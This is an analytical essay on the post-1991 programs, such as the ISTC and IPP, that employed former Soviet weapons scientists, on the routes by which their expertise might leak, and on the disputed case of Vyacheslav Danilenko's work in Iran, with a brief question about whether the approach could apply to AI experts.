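# Keeping former Soviet weapons scientists employed and visible after 1991, and whether the method could work for AI experts

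## What happened to Soviet weapons scientists in 1991, and the programs set up for them

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the institutes that had developed its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (weapons of mass destruction, or WMD) still employed their experts but were quickly losing funding. Western governments feared that some of those experts would sell their knowledge to states that wanted such weapons. From 1992 on, the United States, the European Community, Japan and the financier George Soros paid tens of thousands of scientists in the former Soviet states to do civilian research, mostly in their home countries.

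The term "weapons scientists" is used loosely to include engineers and technicians, and people who built missiles as well as bombs. The danger was called brain drain, which here means weapons knowledge passing to another state or group, whether the scientist emigrates or sells it without leaving the country. The remedy, called redirection, was to pay weapons scientists for civilian work so that they had less reason to sell what they knew.

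### How the Soviet state held its experts

Essentially all Soviet research money came from the central government, and most of the money for applied science went to the military, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), an evaluation requested by the US Defense Department. The ministries for nuclear weapons and for missiles had a large say over research budgets and took many of the country's best engineers. The main bomb-design laboratories were at Arzamas-16, east of Moscow, and Chelyabinsk-70, in the Urals. Other sites made plutonium and enriched uranium, design bureaus such as Makeyev worked on missiles, and other specialists worked on chemical and biological weapons. *Blocking Access to Nuclear Weapons, Materials, and Expertise*, a 1994 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated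 that up to 90 percent of the Soviet Union's technical nuclear expertise was in Russia.

Many of the nuclear experts lived in closed cities, which were fenced towns around a weapons plant or laboratory. Outsiders needed permission to enter these towns. The nuclear complex had up to ten of them, and no official map showed them, according to the Heritage Foundation's 1992 paper *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Baker Focuses On Atomic Waste In Visit to Urals* put the population of Chelyabinsk-65, which produced plutonium, at about 100,000.

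Chelyabinsk-70 sat behind a triple barbed-wire fence, two hours' drive from the nearest large city. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid* recounts that families had worked there for generations and that staff could not travel abroad until 1987. The KGB controlled the movements of military scientists everywhere. In return, the state gave them prestige and steady funding, as well as housing and health care through the institute. At Arzamas-16, people took no leave and received a sizable sum of money instead. A bomb designer before 1991 therefore had little occasion to think about other employers, because he could not go to them, they did not know his name, and his housing came with his job.

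### The collapse in pay

The money had started to shrink before the country did. The National Research Council dates the decline to as early as 1985, and by the mid-1990s many institutes were getting a quarter to a half of their 1980 budgets. Arzamas-16 claimed that its state funding had fallen to about 25 percent of the level before 1991. The accounts of the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St Petersburg, show what a cut of this kind does to a laboratory. In 1991 salaries took 25 percent of its spending and research and equipment 40 to 50 percent. By 1995 salaries took 65 percent and research and equipment 5 to 7. (The director put his whole budget at about 5 percent of its 1991 value in real terms, though the visiting committee could not tell what he had counted.)

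Even so, the salaries were tiny. Committee members repeatedly heard that a mid-level researcher earned $100 a month, and institutes often paid it months late. When an institute won a new contract or grant, it usually used the money to pay overdue salaries.

In dollars, pay looked even lower in early 1992. Stars and Stripes (1992) reported that weapons scientists earned an average of 1,400 rubles a month, when a pound of meat cost 20 rubles. Vladislav Nikitin, the deputy director of Chelyabinsk-70, gave a similar average for his laboratory and a top salary of about 1,500 rubles, which the Los Angeles Times converted to less than $15 at the tourist exchange rate. The difference between $15 and $100 is not evidence of a raise, since the figures come from different years and use different exchange rates, and inflation was severe in between.

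Those 1,400 rubles were still about 50 percent more than the average Russian wage, but far less than a foreign employer could offer. In January 1992 Moscow television reported that Libya had offered several employees of the Kurchatov Institute, the big nuclear research center in Moscow, jobs at $2,000 a month. The broadcast, which is included in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Proliferation Issues* (1992), a US government collection of translated news reports, gave no source for the offer. If the figure was right, it was more than 130 times the top salary at Chelyabinsk-70.

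Food was also short. The Moscow newspaper Izvestiya, in the same collection, reported that the secret settlements near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia had almost no food on sale. Valeriy Takoyev, a former bomb-maker who chaired the city council of Arzamas-16, had sent President Boris Yeltsin a memorandum in December 1991 about the state of the nuclear sector. Izvestiya summed up his view as "a half-starved worker with a nuclear device is a dangerous person." Takoyev worried that specialists who left the city because of the hardship might come together somewhere else. Arzamas-16 had engineers and designers as well as physicists, so such a group could have most of the skills needed to build a bomb. Yeltsin later put both design laboratories under direct Russian control, which the Russian news agencies explained as a way to secure better treatment for the staff.

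### What officials said they feared

In December 1991, the Bush administration worried that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their services to the highest Third World bidder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Washington Insight*. It was considering a Western-financed research fund, part of which would have brought Soviet weapons scientists to Western universities. Secretary of State James Baker visited Chelyabinsk-70 on 14 February 1992 and told about 100 scientists there, "Outlaw regimes and terrorists may try to exploit your situation." He named Libya and Iran as possible buyers.

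The CIA's director, Robert Gates, gave Congress a longer list of weapons programs that March. As he described them in *1992 Congressional Hearings* (Gates, 1992), hired foreign scientists could have helped some programs much more than others. Iraq's nuclear scientists had kept their expertise through the Gulf War, and fissile material would have sped up their work the most. North Korea was close to a nuclear weapon capability and could make fissile material without outside help. Foreign expertise might have mattered most in Iran, which Gates thought unlikely to get a nuclear weapon before 2000, "barring significant technical input from abroad."

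German officials were at least as worried. Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher spoke of "technological mercenaries greedy for money". He wanted states to make it a crime for their nationals to help build WMD abroad, and he wanted a close look at the idea of an international foundation that would use the specialists' knowledge. Russian Foreign Minister Andrey Kozyrev had taken the same concern, which he called "intellectual proliferation", to Bonn in mid-January 1992. He proposed a joint Russian and West European fund.

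Other Russians disputed all of this. A spokesman for the nuclear ministry said the specialists who had taken jobs abroad did not carry nuclear know-how. At Chelyabinsk-70, Nikitin told reporters that nobody had left and that, as far as he knew, nobody had received a foreign offer. He said Baker's talk of a brain drain was giving people the idea.

In early 1992, the evidence that former Soviet weapons scientists were working abroad was poor. A Tunisian magazine claimed that 50 former Soviet nuclear workers were in Iran to assemble bombs from parts sold by Kazakhstan, whose government called the story a provocation. A Danish researcher, citing an official in Moscow, counted about 500 Soviet arms experts at work in South Africa, Liberia, Syria and Pakistan. Izvestiya investigated and found no material evidence of a brain drain. The denials also call for some caution, since a ministry that wanted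 to keep its independence had good reason to make them. Firmer evidence came that December, when Russian authorities stopped over 50 missile specialists from the Makeyev bureau at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea, although *Blocking Access to Nuclear Weapons, Materials, and Expertise* suggests that this may have been a sting. By January 1994, some lower-level scientists had left, most of them for China, but those who could design a bomb from memory had stayed, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Western governments were therefore acting mainly because scientists had the motive and opportunity to leave, as very few cases were known. That is a defensible way to treat a risk of this size, but it left no baseline against which to judge a program later.

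### The law and the programs

In November 1991 the U.S. Congress approved a proposal by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and it became law on 12 December. The Nunn-Lugar law let the Defense Department move $400 million from its existing funds to help destroy and secure Soviet weapons. It also provided for a science center that would give weapons scientists research work. The larger effort that grew out of the law was called Cooperative Threat Reduction.

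Little of the US funding was for scientists. Physics Today (1992) reports $25 million for a center in Moscow and $10 million for one in Kyiv, together less than a tenth of the first $400 million. Spending was also slow. Congress had authorized $1.2 billion by 1994, but by 22 March of that year the Defense Department had committed only $117 million, nearly all of it for American goods and experts.

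The National Research Council credits Germany with the first proposal, in 1991, for an international program to support weapons scientists. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Experts* dates the plan for the Moscow center to Baker's visit to Chelyabinsk-70. Reporters there noticed that salaries were $15 a month, so the West could simply have paid everyone's. Yevgeny Avrorin, the laboratory's scientific director, rejected that idea, saying that a specialist needs interesting work as well as money to live on. Most of the later programs paid for work of some kind, though Soros's first grants were purely emergency aid.

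| Program | Years | Funder | Whom it paid | For what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Science Foundation (ISF) | 1992 to 1996 | George Soros | Scientists in basic research across the former Soviet Union | Emergency grants of $500, then grants to research teams |
| International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), Moscow, now Astana | Agreed 1992, at work from March 1994 | United States, European Union, Japan, later some smaller donors | Weapons scientists and their colleagues in Russia and other former Soviet states | Civilian research projects |
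| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), Kyiv | Agreed 1993, at work from 1995 | United States, Canada, Sweden | Weapons scientists in Ukraine | Civilian research projects |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) | From 1994 | US government, through the Energy Department | Weapons institutes, paired with US laboratories and companies | Projects with commercial potential |
| Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF) | From 1995 | US government and private donors | Scientists in the former Soviet states, including weapons scientists | Research grants; it also carried payments for other programs |
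| Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI) | 1998 to 2006 | US Energy Department | People in Russia's closed nuclear cities | Civilian jobs |

Unlike the other programs, the ISF aimed to save post-Soviet science in general, and weapons scientists benefited only as far as they did basic research. It was also the quickest, making more than 25,000 emergency grants shortly after it opened. The ISTC became the largest program for weapons scientists. By mid-1998 it had funded 593 projects worth nearly $175 million and involving 21,000 scientists and engineers, according to *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998). Not all of these participants were weapons scientists. In the center's own count for 1995, 63 percent of the experts had a background in nuclear weapons, 16 percent in missiles, 4 percent in biological weapons and 3 percent in chemical weapons. The Defense Department also ran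 two programs to convert weapons plants, but these mostly attracted makers of conventional arms.

### Keeping scientists employed, and keeping them visible

The ISTC's declared purpose was employment. Its founding agreement put first the aim of giving weapons scientists a chance to turn their talents to civilian work. The reasoning was that scientists with a wage and a project would have less need to take a salary from a country like Libya.

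Paying for research also let outsiders see who the scientists were and what state their institutes were in. American and Russian bomb designers had met in 1988 during joint work on verifying nuclear tests, and they began exchanging visits almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved. Alessi and Lehman write that these visits let the United States assess the Russian scientists' circumstances before it could offer them much money. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* reports that the IPP's managers later defended their program on the same grounds, saying that joint projects helped the United States understand the condition of the Russian nuclear complex and what went on there.

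A program can keep scientists from selling their knowledge without making their work visible to foreigners, and vice versa. If Yeltsin's government had found the money to pay Arzamas-16 properly, its scientists would have had less reason to leave, but foreigners would have learned nothing about the place. The reverse happened with short research contracts, which, according to the Arms Control Association, tended to go to younger experts who fully expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex. The Americans got to know these experts, but they already had jobs and were not the people most likely to sell their knowledge. The number of scientists under contract is therefore a better measure of contact with the institutes than of how many people the money kept from selling.

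Visibility also provoked political opposition that employment alone would not have. When the ISTC agreement came before the Russian parliament in 1993, opponents argued that diplomatic status for the center's staff would be a license to spy, and that its rights to monitor and audit projects would open highly sensitive sites to foreigners. They had a point, since a donor who checks how an institute spends a grant also learns about the institute. Parliament never ratified the agreement, and the center opened in March 1994 under a provisional protocol, after Yeltsin had dissolved the legislature.

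The first question about these programs is whether they kept weapons knowledge from being sold, and how much they let outsiders see. The second is whether the method would work for AI experts if states agreed to limit AI development and then had to worry that some of those experts would join a project hidden from the other parties to the agreement.

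## Deciding whose knowledge matters and how it could leave

A program that pays weapons scientists needs a list of them, or at least a rule for deciding who qualifies. The United States never had such a list. Sharon Weiner of American University explains in The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) that Russia was reluctant to name its WMD experts, mostly for national security reasons, and that insisting on names might have stalled cooperation indefinitely. American officials therefore worked from estimates, the largest of which is about 2,000 times the smallest, mainly because they cover different groups of people.

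### Five hundred people or a million

In the early 1990s, the usual estimate in Washington was that 500 former Soviet scientists posed a proliferation risk: 200 in nuclear weapons, 200 in rockets and 100 in chemical and biological weapons. The experts who made this estimate counted people who could lead a weapons program. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, calls it "grossly off the mark". He argues that most countries of concern already had leaders for their programs and were looking for specialists who could fill in particular technical details. They had even more use for engineers and technicians who had helped turn a design into a working weapon.

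Schweitzer starts from the nearly one million people who worked in Soviet weapons and missile facilities. He thinks most of them would not have interested foreign governments, which usually had their own well-trained scientists, many educated in the United States or Europe. Those governments lacked people with years of practice in building and testing real weapons. He counts 60,000 people with that experience: 30,000 from the aerospace industry, 20,000 from the nuclear complex and 10,000 from the chemical and biological sectors.

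*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress, gives a similar figure. Officials at the Moscow and Kyiv science centers estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists were working when the Soviet Union collapsed. That range leaves out thousands of junior scientists and technicians, while Schweitzer's 60,000 includes technicians, so the two figures support each other less than they seem to.

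Estimates of the number of people in the Soviet biological weapons program depend heavily on whether they include technicians. Kenneth Alibek was once deputy director for science at Biopreparat, a pharmaceutical complex that served as cover for much of the program. He counted about 70,000 scientists and technicians across all the ministries involved, according to Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Biopreparat alone had some 40,000 employees, but only about 9,000 were scientists and engineers. GAO's *Biological Weapons* gives a figure of as many as 15,000 underpaid scientists and researchers, and Schweitzer's 10,000 includes chemical weapons as well. The estimates also differ partly because Alibek was describing the Soviet program before the institutes lost much of their staff.

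The definition also determines the budget. In May 1994 a scientist in the former Soviet Union could live on about $300 to $400 a month, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994). The last column of the table shows that amount multiplied by each estimate.

| Who counts | Number | Source of the estimate | Cost of one year's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
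| People able to lead a weapons program | 500 | Washington's early estimate, in Schweitzer | About $2 million |
| Senior weapons scientists | 30,000 to 75,000 | Science center officials, in GAO | $108 million to $360 million |
| Specialists with hands-on weapons experience | 60,000 | Schweitzer | $216 million to $288 million |
| Scientists and technicians in biological weapons work | 70,000 | Alibek, in Issues in Science and Technology | $252 million to $336 million |
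| All technical staff in weapons and missile work | Nearly 1 million | Schweitzer | $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion |

These sums cover only wages, not equipment or administration. From 1994 to early 2001, the United States appropriated $227 million for the two science centers. That would have paid 500 people for about a century, or Schweitzer's 60,000 for roughly one year.

For the science centers, the State Department concentrated on senior scientists, whom it considered more dangerous than junior staff or technicians. Its reviewers recommended against projects with teams that were less than half senior weapons scientists. In 2000, about 6,500 senior weapons scientists worked on US-funded projects, between 9 and 22 percent of the estimated total.

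Other programs used looser rules. One treated anyone with an advanced degree in biology as a potential biological weapons scientist. Some projects counted anyone who worked at an institute with some WMD function and was old enough to have worked there in Soviet times. An Energy Department program paid for community development and jobs for anyone living in a closed nuclear city. Weiner concludes that at least half the money went to people with no skills relevant to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. She blames this partly on the pressure to show results.

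A narrower but perhaps more serious gap concerned people who had left their institutes. According to The Diplomat, the programs covered only experts whom an institute still employed, so Vyacheslav Danilenko, the specialist later accused of helping Iran, would not have been eligible. Schweitzer thought that about a third of his 60,000, or some 20,000 people, had retired or gone into business. He also cited reports that Chinese aerospace organizations were recruiting retired weapons specialists in the Urals.

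Tucker writes that some directors of biological institutes dismissed junior scientists and technicians to keep their best people. At the institute in Obolensk, near Moscow, total staff fell by 54 percent from 1990 to 1996, while the number of scientists with doctorates fell by only 28 percent. Grants for senior scientists at such an institute therefore went to the people the director was already trying hardest to keep. The dismissed technicians had neither a salary nor a grant, even though they might know how to handle a virulent strain or build the small bombs that spread it.

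### How knowledge can leave

The American programs tended to assume that a scientist would sell his knowledge by moving abroad. The missile specialists from the Makeyev bureau whom Russian authorities stopped at a Moscow airport in 1992 matched that assumption. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* reports that Anatoliy Rubtsov began recruiting weapons specialists that February in Miass, a town near Chelyabinsk, offering $1,500 to $4,000 a month for work abroad, including in North Korea. A Russian security official, Valery Tretyakov, told the news agency Itar-Tass that a recruiter in Miass, apparently Rubtsov, claimed to have Moscow's authorization. The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure* reports that Russia expelled two North Korean diplomats over the affair.

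Accounts of the incident disagree about when it happened and how many people were involved. Tretyakov dated it to October 1992. So does the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests*, which counts more than 60 missile specialists. The Office of Technology Assessment dates it to December and gives a count of over 50. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, which draws on Washington Post reporting, dates it to the summer of 1993 and counts more than 60 scientists and family members. The 1993 date is almost certainly wrong, because Moscow News had published interviews with several of the scientists by April of that year. October 1992 seems the most likely, because a Russian security official gave that month soon afterwards, though there may have been two attempts. If the 60 included spouses and children, there were fewer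 experts than most accounts suggest.

It is also unclear how much the arrests achieved. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, thought the paper trail of Russian help to North Korea's missile program ended in the early 1990s. Other experts believed the help had continued.

Few researchers of any kind emigrated permanently. Schweitzer writes that after many Jewish specialists left at the start of the 1990s, fewer than 1 percent of those remaining followed. In 1996 about 4,000 Russian researchers, most presumably without a weapons background, were working abroad on contracts of more than three months. He guessed that several hundred of them were in countries that worried the West. A Pentagon adviser counted about 300 scientists formerly at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, who had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but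 nobody knew how many were in countries suspected of developing biological weapons.

A scientist could also look for a buyer himself. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at Obolensk, wrote in his 1995 memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. In May 1993 he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. Neither replied, according to Issues in Science and Technology. This is his own account, but he had little reason to invent something so unflattering. It shows that a senior biological weapons scientist was willing to sell his expertise and that, on those two occasions at least, he failed only because nobody accepted.

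Schweitzer thought knowledge was more likely to leave through short, officially approved trips abroad than through emigration. In two weeks at a foreign institute, a specialist can answer questions that have held up its staff for months, then return to his family and job. Sometimes the employer arranged the trip. In July 1998 Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, admitted that two air-defense missile firms had sent employees to work in Iran on falsified documents to get around travel restrictions. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, report that case and a claim by Chinese sources that Ukrainian missile experts had helped on site with a North Korean missile test that August.

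Some work did not require travel. Tucker describes "moonlighting by modem", in which a poorly paid scientist advises a foreign weapons project by e-mail or fax alongside his legitimate work. He presents this and the sale of documents describing how to produce biological weapons as possibilities. There is somewhat more evidence from China. The Office of Technology Assessment relays reports that Russian scientists were working for Chinese employers, both in China and by e-mail, for about $24,000 a year. Chinese media reportedly put the number recruited at up to 3,000, which may be an exaggeration. China already had nuclear weapons, so the United States worried partly that it would improve its missiles and partly that it would pass the technology to states such as Pakistan.

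The seller could also be an institute or company, and individual scientists might then have little say. In 1994 and 1995, Iraqi agents negotiated for missile technology with the Yuzhmash plant in Ukraine and two Russian firms, Mars Rotor and Energomash. Foreign agents also approached biological weapons scientists about projects inside Russia, often under the cover of ordinary business. State secrecy rules were supposed to prevent the worst of this, but Schweitzer warns that the security services might relax them if officials in Moscow thought the price was high enough.

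Finally, the buyer can send students. Parrish and Robinson call this "brain drain through training" and say it was a growing part of the problem by the late 1990s. Their main example is the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg, where, according to the United States, Iranian students were learning missile technology. After repeated American protests, Russia closed the students' program in July 1998, citing national security. Western sources also accused the Bauman university in Moscow of training Iranian missile specialists. Researchers who spoke to faculty there in September 1999 found that they had a weak grasp of nonproliferation issues. A lecturer who teaches a standard engineering course may not think of himself as passing on weapons knowledge. If his students go on to build missiles, their country gains a group of its own experts instead of one hired foreigner.

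### Why most people did not sell

The wages offered abroad were many times what weapons scientists earned at home, yet the mass departure that newspapers predicted in 1992 never came. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in RAND's *Diversion of Nuclear, Biological, and Chemical Weapons Expertise*, argue that a simple supply-and-demand model leaves out the barriers and disincentives that kept the number of cases of diversion low. They also include skilled technicians, retirees, and key administrative and support staff in the threat, since these people can provide sensitive information too.

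Tucker writes that few Russians wanted to leave their family and friends for a foreign culture, even for more money. Schweitzer mentions other barriers, namely loyalty to Russia and to the institute, awareness of what the knowledge could do, and a reluctance to deal with unknown foreigners without official permission. In the early years, most people also expected the economic crisis to pass, so it was reasonable to wait. Buyers had difficulty finding the right specialist in a secret system, and brokers saw a business opportunity in this. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet from a Hong Kong firm, the Sun Shine Industrial Company, which claimed to hold detailed files on hundreds of former Soviet rocket, missile and nuclear weapons experts who were willing to work abroad.

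One Moscow institute that had worked on missile defense shows how strong the barriers could be. It had shrunk from more than 10,000 employees to 2,500, its managers had gone three years without pay, and it stayed open by renting out four floors to Chinese traders. Representatives of Middle Eastern countries approached physicists from this and other Moscow institutes, some of whom were getting by on repairing video recorders. The physicists said they had turned the offers down. (They would hardly have told a reporter otherwise.)

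There are reasons to be careful with RAND's argument. Nobody knows how many cases there were, only how many came to light, and a consultation by e-mail is much harder to detect than 50 people at an airport. Not everyone shared the scruples, either. In March 1993, two working Russian nuclear physicists said on French television that they saw nothing wrong with helping Iraq or Libya get the bomb. Some barriers also weakened over time, so the low number of departures in 1992 did not guarantee low numbers in later years. By 1999, Schweitzer writes, people no longer believed that the crisis would be short, and institutes were less hesitant about where their money came from.

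### What a salary grant can change

The barriers help explain how a small grant could work. In 2000 the science centers paid senior scientists about $20 to $22 a day, when the average wage in Russia was about $4. That was less than $500 a month, far below the $1,500 to $4,000 on offer in Miass or the $5,000 that Iran reportedly offered biologists. But a grant let scientists stay at home, which US officials thought was its main attraction. For someone who already preferred to stay, it only had to make staying bearable. The route that grants could best affect was therefore emigration by people still employed at an institute.

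The grants' effect on moonlighting and short trips is less certain. The money gave scientists less reason to take a second job, but the projects did not fill their time. According to GAO, three quarters of the senior scientists on US-funded projects in 2000 spent four and a half months or less on them that year, and would have earned at most about $2,000 for the work. The project agreements did not allow auditors to track what the scientists did the rest of the time. A scientist could take a grant and also advise a foreign program. Grants also did nothing for retirees and dismissed technicians unless an institute took them back.

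Paying scientists can do little to stop knowledge from leaving through contracts and teaching. A director who signs a contract with a foreign government is trying to keep a whole institute open, and a science center grant gave the institute no more than 10 percent of the project's cost for overheads such as heat and electricity. Universities also needed money. Soviet universities had taught many foreign students for free, but after the budget cuts of the early 1990s, Russian universities expected foreigners to pay full tuition and recruited more of them. Parrish and Robinson found that the American programs did not appear to have targeted technical universities. Paying the lecturers would not have replaced the tuition fees anyway, and the decision to close the Iranian program in St Petersburg lay with the Russian government.

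## The Danilenko case: a Soviet-trained explosives specialist in Iran

The best-known alleged case of a former Soviet weapons scientist helping a foreign nuclear program is that of Vyacheslav Danilenko. He was an explosives specialist who spent about three decades at the weapons institute in Chelyabinsk-70 and later worked in Iran, from about 1996 to about 2002. He and the Iranian government both say he was helping to make nanodiamonds there, which are tiny diamonds formed in explosions. But in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop explosives technology of use in a nuclear weapon. The IAEA did not name the expert, but the press identified him as Danilenko. He denied the charge, and the IAEA's final assessment in 2015 left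 the question open.

### From Chelyabinsk-70 to a diamond plant

Danilenko, born in 1934, probably came to Chelyabinsk-70 in the late 1950s. He joined its gas dynamics group, which studied explosions and shock waves. Bomb designers needed this research to know how materials behave when an explosion compresses them.

The diamond work began in the same group. In 1960 the institute's scientific leader, Zababakhin, started experiments to test whether an explosion could turn graphite into diamond. In *Из истории открытия синтеза наноалмазов* ("From the history of the discovery of nanodiamond synthesis"), Danilenko (2004) recounts that in July 1963 he and two colleagues set off a charge without graphite, as a control, and found diamond anyway. It had formed from the carbon in the explosive. They ran about a hundred more experiments by 1965, but the Soviet Union classified all work on making diamonds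 as top secret, so the results went into closed reports. Other Soviet institutes received some of these reports only in 1987. By then, groups in Novosibirsk and Kyiv had independently discovered the same process.

Danilenko left the institute in 1989 or 1991 (accounts differ) and moved to Ukraine. In 1992 he and a partner, Volodymyr Padalko, began making nanodiamonds at the company ALIT. The plant, in Zhytomyr, was built around a large explosion chamber that Danilenko had designed.

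Their timing was bad. According to Danilenko, the Soviet Union had built far more nanodiamond capacity than anyone needed, and small-scale production was unprofitable from 1993 to 2003. Chelyabinsk-70 closed its own diamond laboratory for lack of industrial customers. ALIT seems to have struggled but survived, since Danilenko still gave it as his address in 2004.

### The contract with Iran

In mid-1995, when he was short of money, Danilenko contacted the Iranian embassy and offered his expertise in nanodiamonds, according to *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?* by Albright, Brannan and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. They had seen IAEA documents on the case. At the end of the year an Iranian scientist, Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, replied, and the two men signed a contract.

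Albright and colleagues write that, at the time of the 1995 contract, Shahmoradi worked at Sharif University of Technology and also headed the Physics Research Center, through which, according to the IAEA's information, Iran managed an undeclared nuclear program. (Iran told the IAEA that the center's purpose was defense against nuclear attacks and accidents.) The journalist Gareth Porter, in *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011), writes instead that Shahmoradi was only at the university in 1995 and took over the center later. If that is right, Danilenko may have thought he was signing with an academic. Porter adds that Sharif was the natural place for nanodiamond research, but his evidence is a nanotechnology institute that the university set up in 2005, ten years after the contract.

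In Iran, Danilenko worked on a diamond-making facility and lectured on the physics of explosions. He told the IAEA that he had also built a cylinder to contain explosions, but that it was not designed for the kind of experiment that worried the inspectors. He did not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes. According to officials quoted in The Fiscal Times' *Iran Near Nuke Capability* (2011), he said he thought he was only helping with civilian engineering. There was no evidence that the Russian government knew what he was doing.

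### What the IAEA alleged in 2011

The IAEA was most certain that the expert had been in Iran, which it had verified through three separate routes, including a meeting with him. For his background it relied on a member state, which said he had spent much of his career in his home country's nuclear weapons program. The most serious charge was that his work had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives and the instruments for measuring the tests. The IAEA wrote that there were "strong indications" of this, but it published little of the evidence behind them.

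Albright and colleagues report that a measuring technique in one of Danilenko's papers closely resembled one in material about Iran's experiments that a member state gave the IAEA. They also argue that Iran was unlikely to have designed such a sophisticated system on its own. The resemblance is the most specific evidence made public, but it does not show that Danilenko handed over the technique in person, because Iranian engineers could have read his papers.

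Albright and colleagues also argued from cover stories, saying that in every case they had studied of a scientist helping a secret nuclear program, the scientist had first offered something harmless. Some of these scientists had meant no harm at the start and were drawn in by money. By itself, this pattern doesn't show how suspicious a harmless offer is, because they looked only at people who did end up helping a weapons program. They would also need to count the scientists who made such an offer and never went further.

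### The case that he only made diamonds

Danilenko told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that he was "not a nuclear scientist" and had not founded Iran's nuclear program, according to The World's *Vyacheslav Danilenko, Russian scientist, denies helping Iran build bomb* (2016). Nobody had accused him of founding it, and an explosives specialist could help with a bomb without being a nuclear scientist. About a week later, he went further in a Radio Free Europe interview quoted by Porter, saying that he had not helped to model warheads at Chelyabinsk-70 and that everything he did in Iran concerned diamonds. He also said he had "strong doubts" that Iran had a nuclear weapons program in those years.

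His account of the product is plausible. Industry uses nanodiamonds in lubricants and polishes, as Kommersant explained in a report that Worldcrunch carried in English, and to make coatings more resistant to wear. Porter (2011), in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, points out that Iran had an ambitious nanotechnology program and that nanodiamonds were one of its main interests. He argues that Danilenko had worked only on nanodiamonds since the start of his career and was one of the world's leading experts in them. In his view, an IAEA member state learned that Danilenko had worked at a warhead institute and assumed that he had worked on warheads, and the agency never checked. Porter thinks the state was almost certainly Israel, which wanted to turn world opinion against Iran's nuclear program.

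Porter is right that the IAEA relied on an unnamed government for an important part of its case, but Danilenko is unlikely to have worked only on diamonds. In his own history he describes a long halt in active nanodiamond research that lasted until 1982, and he does not say what he worked on during it. He was employed at a nuclear weapons institute throughout. In *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, a reply to Porter from Albright's institute, Gorwitz adds that Danilenko's first published papers, in 1987 and 1989, were about explosions and how to measure them.

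Cheryl Rofer, who had reviewed project proposals for the ISTC, argued in Phronesisaical's *Vyacheslav Danilenko, Nuclear Weapons Scientist?* (2011) that the Soviet Union did not bring people to its secret cities to do unclassified research. In her view, the diamond project probably grew out of weapons research and contributed to it. Even if Danilenko had never worked on a weapons project, he used the same test facilities as the people who did, and his clearances allowed him to know about their work.

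These arguments make it likely that Danilenko knew things that would have been useful to a bomb program, but they do not show that he told the Iranians. Gorwitz concedes that open sources do not reveal how much Danilenko shared.

A separate dispute was over whether Danilenko had helped Iran build a steel chamber for containing explosions. The IAEA had information that Iran installed a large cylindrical one in 2000 at Parchin, a military complex, and that it matched a chamber in Danilenko's publications. Unnamed diplomats told the Associated Press that Padalko, whom they described as Danilenko's son-in-law, had said Danilenko helped build it. Danilenko denied this.

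One critic, Robert Kelley, was a nuclear engineer who had been the IAEA's chief weapons inspector in Iraq. He said that the chamber was too small for the weapons tests the IAEA had in mind, and that such tests are done outdoors anyway. "We've been led by the nose to believe that this container is important," he told an interviewer. According to *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, an essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute where Kelley worked, the only public evidence for the chamber was a very simple drawing. The drawing resembled one in Danilenko's book on chambers for making industrial diamonds.

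The size of the Parchin chamber does not settle what it was for, though both sides drew conclusions from it. The diplomats said the chamber was much too large for nanodiamonds. Porter replied that the IAEA was claiming the opposite by tracing it to a diamond-maker's design. He also noted that Danilenko's chamber in Ukraine was built for 10 kilograms of explosive, whereas the one at Parchin was supposed to hold up to 70. But Danilenko's history mentions a 1991 diamond experiment that used 140 kilograms in a bigger chamber.

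Albright acknowledged that the IAEA had not shown what part, if any, Danilenko played in the chamber. But the IAEA's main charge against the foreign expert concerned the system for setting off explosives and the measuring equipment, so it could be true even if Kelley is right about Parchin.

### What the IAEA concluded in 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed to answer the IAEA's remaining questions by the end of the year. This led to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), issued that December. In 2011 the IAEA had strong indications that the foreign expert's work assisted Iran. The 2015 report said only that the information the agency held in 2011 indicated that Iran "could have benefitted" from him. But it stated as fact that he had worked in a nuclear weapons program, without attributing this to a member state. Iran confirmed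 that he had been in the country, though it gave the years as 1996 to 2001, and repeated that he was there for nanodiamonds.

Iran said it had needed the explosives technology for conventional munitions since the mid-1990s, and it showed inspectors some examples. It denied having done the version of the work that most concerned the IAEA. The IAEA concluded that the technology had features relevant to a nuclear weapon and to "a small number of alternative applications", which left room for Iran's explanation without endorsing it.

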